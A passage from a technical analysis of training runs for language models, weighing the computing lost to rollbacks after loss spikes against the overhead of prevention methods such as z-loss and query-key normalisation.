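| 3.7 billion | 0.09 | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| 32 billion | 1.2 | 1.2% | 0.5% to 3.2% |
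| 7 billion | 3.9 | 3.9% | 3.0% to 86% |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 13.8 | 13.8% | 5.3% to 58% |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 4.6 | 4.6% | 2.6% to 17% |

The figure for the 3.7-billion-parameter model is almost exact because it had only one rollback, of 453 steps. The team also left 225 spikes in the run's history. Prevention with an overhead of even 0.1% would have used more computing than it saved in that run, although the spikes may have done harm that the count of discarded steps doesn't include.

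For the largest model, prevention is easy to justify if it adds very little computing. An overhead of 0.1% in the first phase would use about as much computing as 240 steps, so preventing a single rollback of 1,000 steps would save about four times as much as the overhead used. Methods such as z-loss and centring add little overhead, and the main uncertainty is whether they would prevent the spikes that actually occur.

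The choice is less clear when prevention takes more computing. Suppose a method has an overhead of 10%, roughly what Anson and Aitchison's speed comparison suggests for query-key normalisation. In the first phase, it would have to prevent about three quarters of the rollbacks to save as much computing as it uses. In the second, it would use more than it saved even if it prevented all of them. Engineers usually choose such a method before the run starts, so the overhead should be compared with the average of $w$ over both phases. That average is 8.9%, which makes a 10% overhead slightly too high.

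These figures leave out the time it takes to restart a run. The forty or so attempts from step 200,500 discarded only about 20 steps each and don't count as rollbacks, but the software had to reload the model every time.

They also leave out failures that engineers can't repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run without prevention has a 2% chance of a late failure that ruins it after 80% of its steps. The expected loss of 1.6% of a run raises the total from 8.9% to about 10.5%. The method with the 10% overhead would then be worth using if it stopped every rollback and removed the risk of late failure.
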